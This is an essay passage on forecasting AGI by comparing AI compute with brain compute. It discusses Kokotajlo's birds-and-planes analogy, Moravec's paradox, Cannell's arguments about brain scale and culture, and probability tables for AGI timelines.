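Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, points out that powered flight did arrive around the time engines matched birds' muscles in power for their weight. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he imagines someone in the late 1800s using that comparison to forecast when powered flight will be invented. A sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds soar without flapping or keep their balance, and that evolution took an enormous number of attempts to get flight right.

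The sceptic would have been wrong. Figures that a research assistant collected for Kokotajlo show that the power-to-weight ratios of engines improved until they reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The Wright brothers' engine was close to that level. Kokotajlo concludes that the decade in which the aeroplane was invented depended on engines, and that ingenuity determined who invented it.

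The data are rough, since the figure for birds comes from one species and many of the early steam engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive. A bigger problem is that flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo thought of it partly because it fits. He calls it weak evidence and says he would like a wider survey of machines that do what some animal does.

There is also a difference between flight and intelligence that limits the comparison. The power an aircraft needs to stay level follows from physics:

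power ÷ weight = speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag)

An aircraft that flies at 14 metres per second with eight times as much lift as drag needs 1.75 watts for each newton of weight, or about 17 watts per kilogram, before propeller losses. An engineer could calculate this without studying birds. Birds and aircraft also fly through the same air, so it isn't surprising that their power requirements are similar. Nobody has an equation for the FLOP/s a mind needs, so forecasters look at brains.

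The comparison is more useful against a common objection to the idea that AGI could arrive soon. People often list things that brains do and AI can't, such as learning from few examples, and infer that AGI must be far off. Kokotajlo replies that evolution would have made the brain intricate and efficient even if a simple network ten times larger would be enough, because a larger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder. People who raise the objection need to show that AGI requires the missing ability and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Aircraft fly without a bird's energy efficiency, and controlling them in the air turned out to be easier than it looked.

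Kokotajlo's own milestone was a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. He didn't define "size" or "training time", so it's hard to say when AI passes it. GPT-4's training compute passed Cotra's figure for a human lifetime in 2023. The optimist in Kokotajlo's comparison expected the remaining details to take "a few years", and that period isn't quite over.

### One ladder or several?

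Ranking the bee, the rat and the human assumes that intelligence is one quantity and that each level includes the ones below. Cannell defends the ranking by imagining a committee of experts who sort brains by intelligence. He says they might argue about a dolphin and a crow but would agree that a roundworm is less intelligent than a person. That is probably true, but agreement about animals doesn't mean that AI has to develop in the same order.

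Moravec himself gave a reason to doubt that matching a brain's computing power will be a milestone for general intelligence. In *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games, while a one-year-old child still saw and moved far better than they did. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but has had very little time to work on abstract reasoning. Abstract reasoning may therefore take much less computation than perception and movement, even though we find it harder.

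AI in 2026 fits this pattern. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but nobody has built an artificial rat yet. In 2023 Anthony Zador and other neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test" for the missing skills. To pass, an artificial animal would have to behave as well as the real one in its own surroundings. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. They argued that human intelligence is built on abilities people share with other animals, and that AI should master those abilities first.

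AI has become capable at mathematics and software without first gaining these skills, so someone in 2015 who thought a robotic rat had to come before AI mathematicians would have predicted their arrival too late. How much these skills matter for forecasting AGI depends largely on its definition. If AGI only has to do what people do at a computer, a rat's skills may be irrelevant, but if it has to include skilled physical work, they may be the last part to arrive.

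Cannell can answer that the scale still works if you compare an AI system with the part of the brain that does the same task. He estimates that the language areas of a human brain perform about 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up, roughly three times what it took to train GPT-3. On this view, AI gains each ability when its training roughly matches the computation in that part of the brain, and robots lag because of their power supply, memory and bodies. But if each ability has its own scale, passing the total for the whole brain is no longer a particular milestone.

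### What makes people different?

The milestone would also mean little if human intelligence came from a special design that other animals lack, because an AI developer with a brain's worth of computing power would still have to discover that design. Cannell thinks there is no such design. The main parts of the human brain are present in other mammals, and he argues that the human line split from other apes too recently for a major new part to have evolved. The changes were in brain size and the length of childhood.

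Elephants are only an apparent counterexample. They have about three times as many neurons as people, but most are in the cerebellum and have few connections. An elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

Brain size alone can't explain technology, so Cannell also credits culture. Once our ancestors could use language to pass on what they learned, each generation could start from what the last one knew. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁶ bits through the senses by age 30, while humanity as a whole has taken in about 10²⁷. Someone who grows up with language and schooling gets a compressed version of humanity's experience. He thinks a human raised by animals would be only a clever animal.

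A critic on LessWrong accepted that much of what we know is learned but thought that design still mattered, because a badly designed system can use any amount of computing and learn nothing. On this view, evolution must have found a good design at some stage. Another reader cited an experiment in which young mice did better on several learning tests after human glial cells were transplanted into their brains. Cannell found this surprising and said the mice might learn faster but use more energy, which would still be an adjustment to the usual mammal design.

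If Cannell is right, the case for parity is stronger in that developers have no secret design to discover, and AI already has access to culture because it trains on what people have written. But the case is also weaker, because a brain's computing power then explains only part of human ability. Early humans had brains about as large as ours long before anyone invented writing or mathematics, so even in our own species, computing power did not guarantee the achievements that forecasters care about.

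### Necessary, sufficient or weak evidence?

If matching a brain's computing power were necessary for AGI, AGI could not arrive before computers reached that level. On the central estimate they reached it in 2011, so the requirement no longer rules out any future date. If every neuron needs Beniaguev's network, however, supercomputers won't reach that level until about 2037, and the requirement would still rule out earlier dates. But there is little reason to think matching the brain is necessary, since engineers may find methods that need less computing power than those evolution found. Shulman suggests, more modestly, that a system smaller than an insect's brain is unlikely to be AGI.

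If parity were immediately sufficient for AGI, AGI would have arrived around 2011. A forecaster can add time for research, but the forecast then depends mostly on assumptions about that research. Assuming 1,000 attempts a year moves the date to 2030 for supercomputers, or to about now for AI clusters. Assuming 100,000 would put it more than eight years later. We can't determine the right number of attempts by measuring brains.

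As *weak evidence*, the brain helps a forecaster decide how to spread probability over the amounts of computation that AGI might require. Shulman recommends spreading it fairly evenly across factors of ten, up to a limit somewhere below the computation that evolution used. For example, suppose that developers have reached 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2020 terms, without producing AGI, and that the requirement is equally likely to be in any of the factors of ten between there and some upper limit.

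| Upper limit (FLOP) | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI in the first year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹, Cotra's evolution anchor | 10.7-fold | 9% | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2.4-fold | 3% | 2041 |
| 10³⁶ | 10.7-fold | 17% | 2029 |
| 10³⁶ | 2.4-fold | 6% | 2034 |

The growth rates are Alexander's figure for recent years and the rate implied by Cotra's assumptions. Biology sets only the upper limit here, and lowering that limit by a factor of 100,000 brings the median forward by three to seven years. The growth rate matters at least as much, and it depends on chip prices, spending and algorithms. If growth slowed sharply, the chance of AGI in each later year would also fall, which is why Shulman expects the next decade or so to matter more than later decades.
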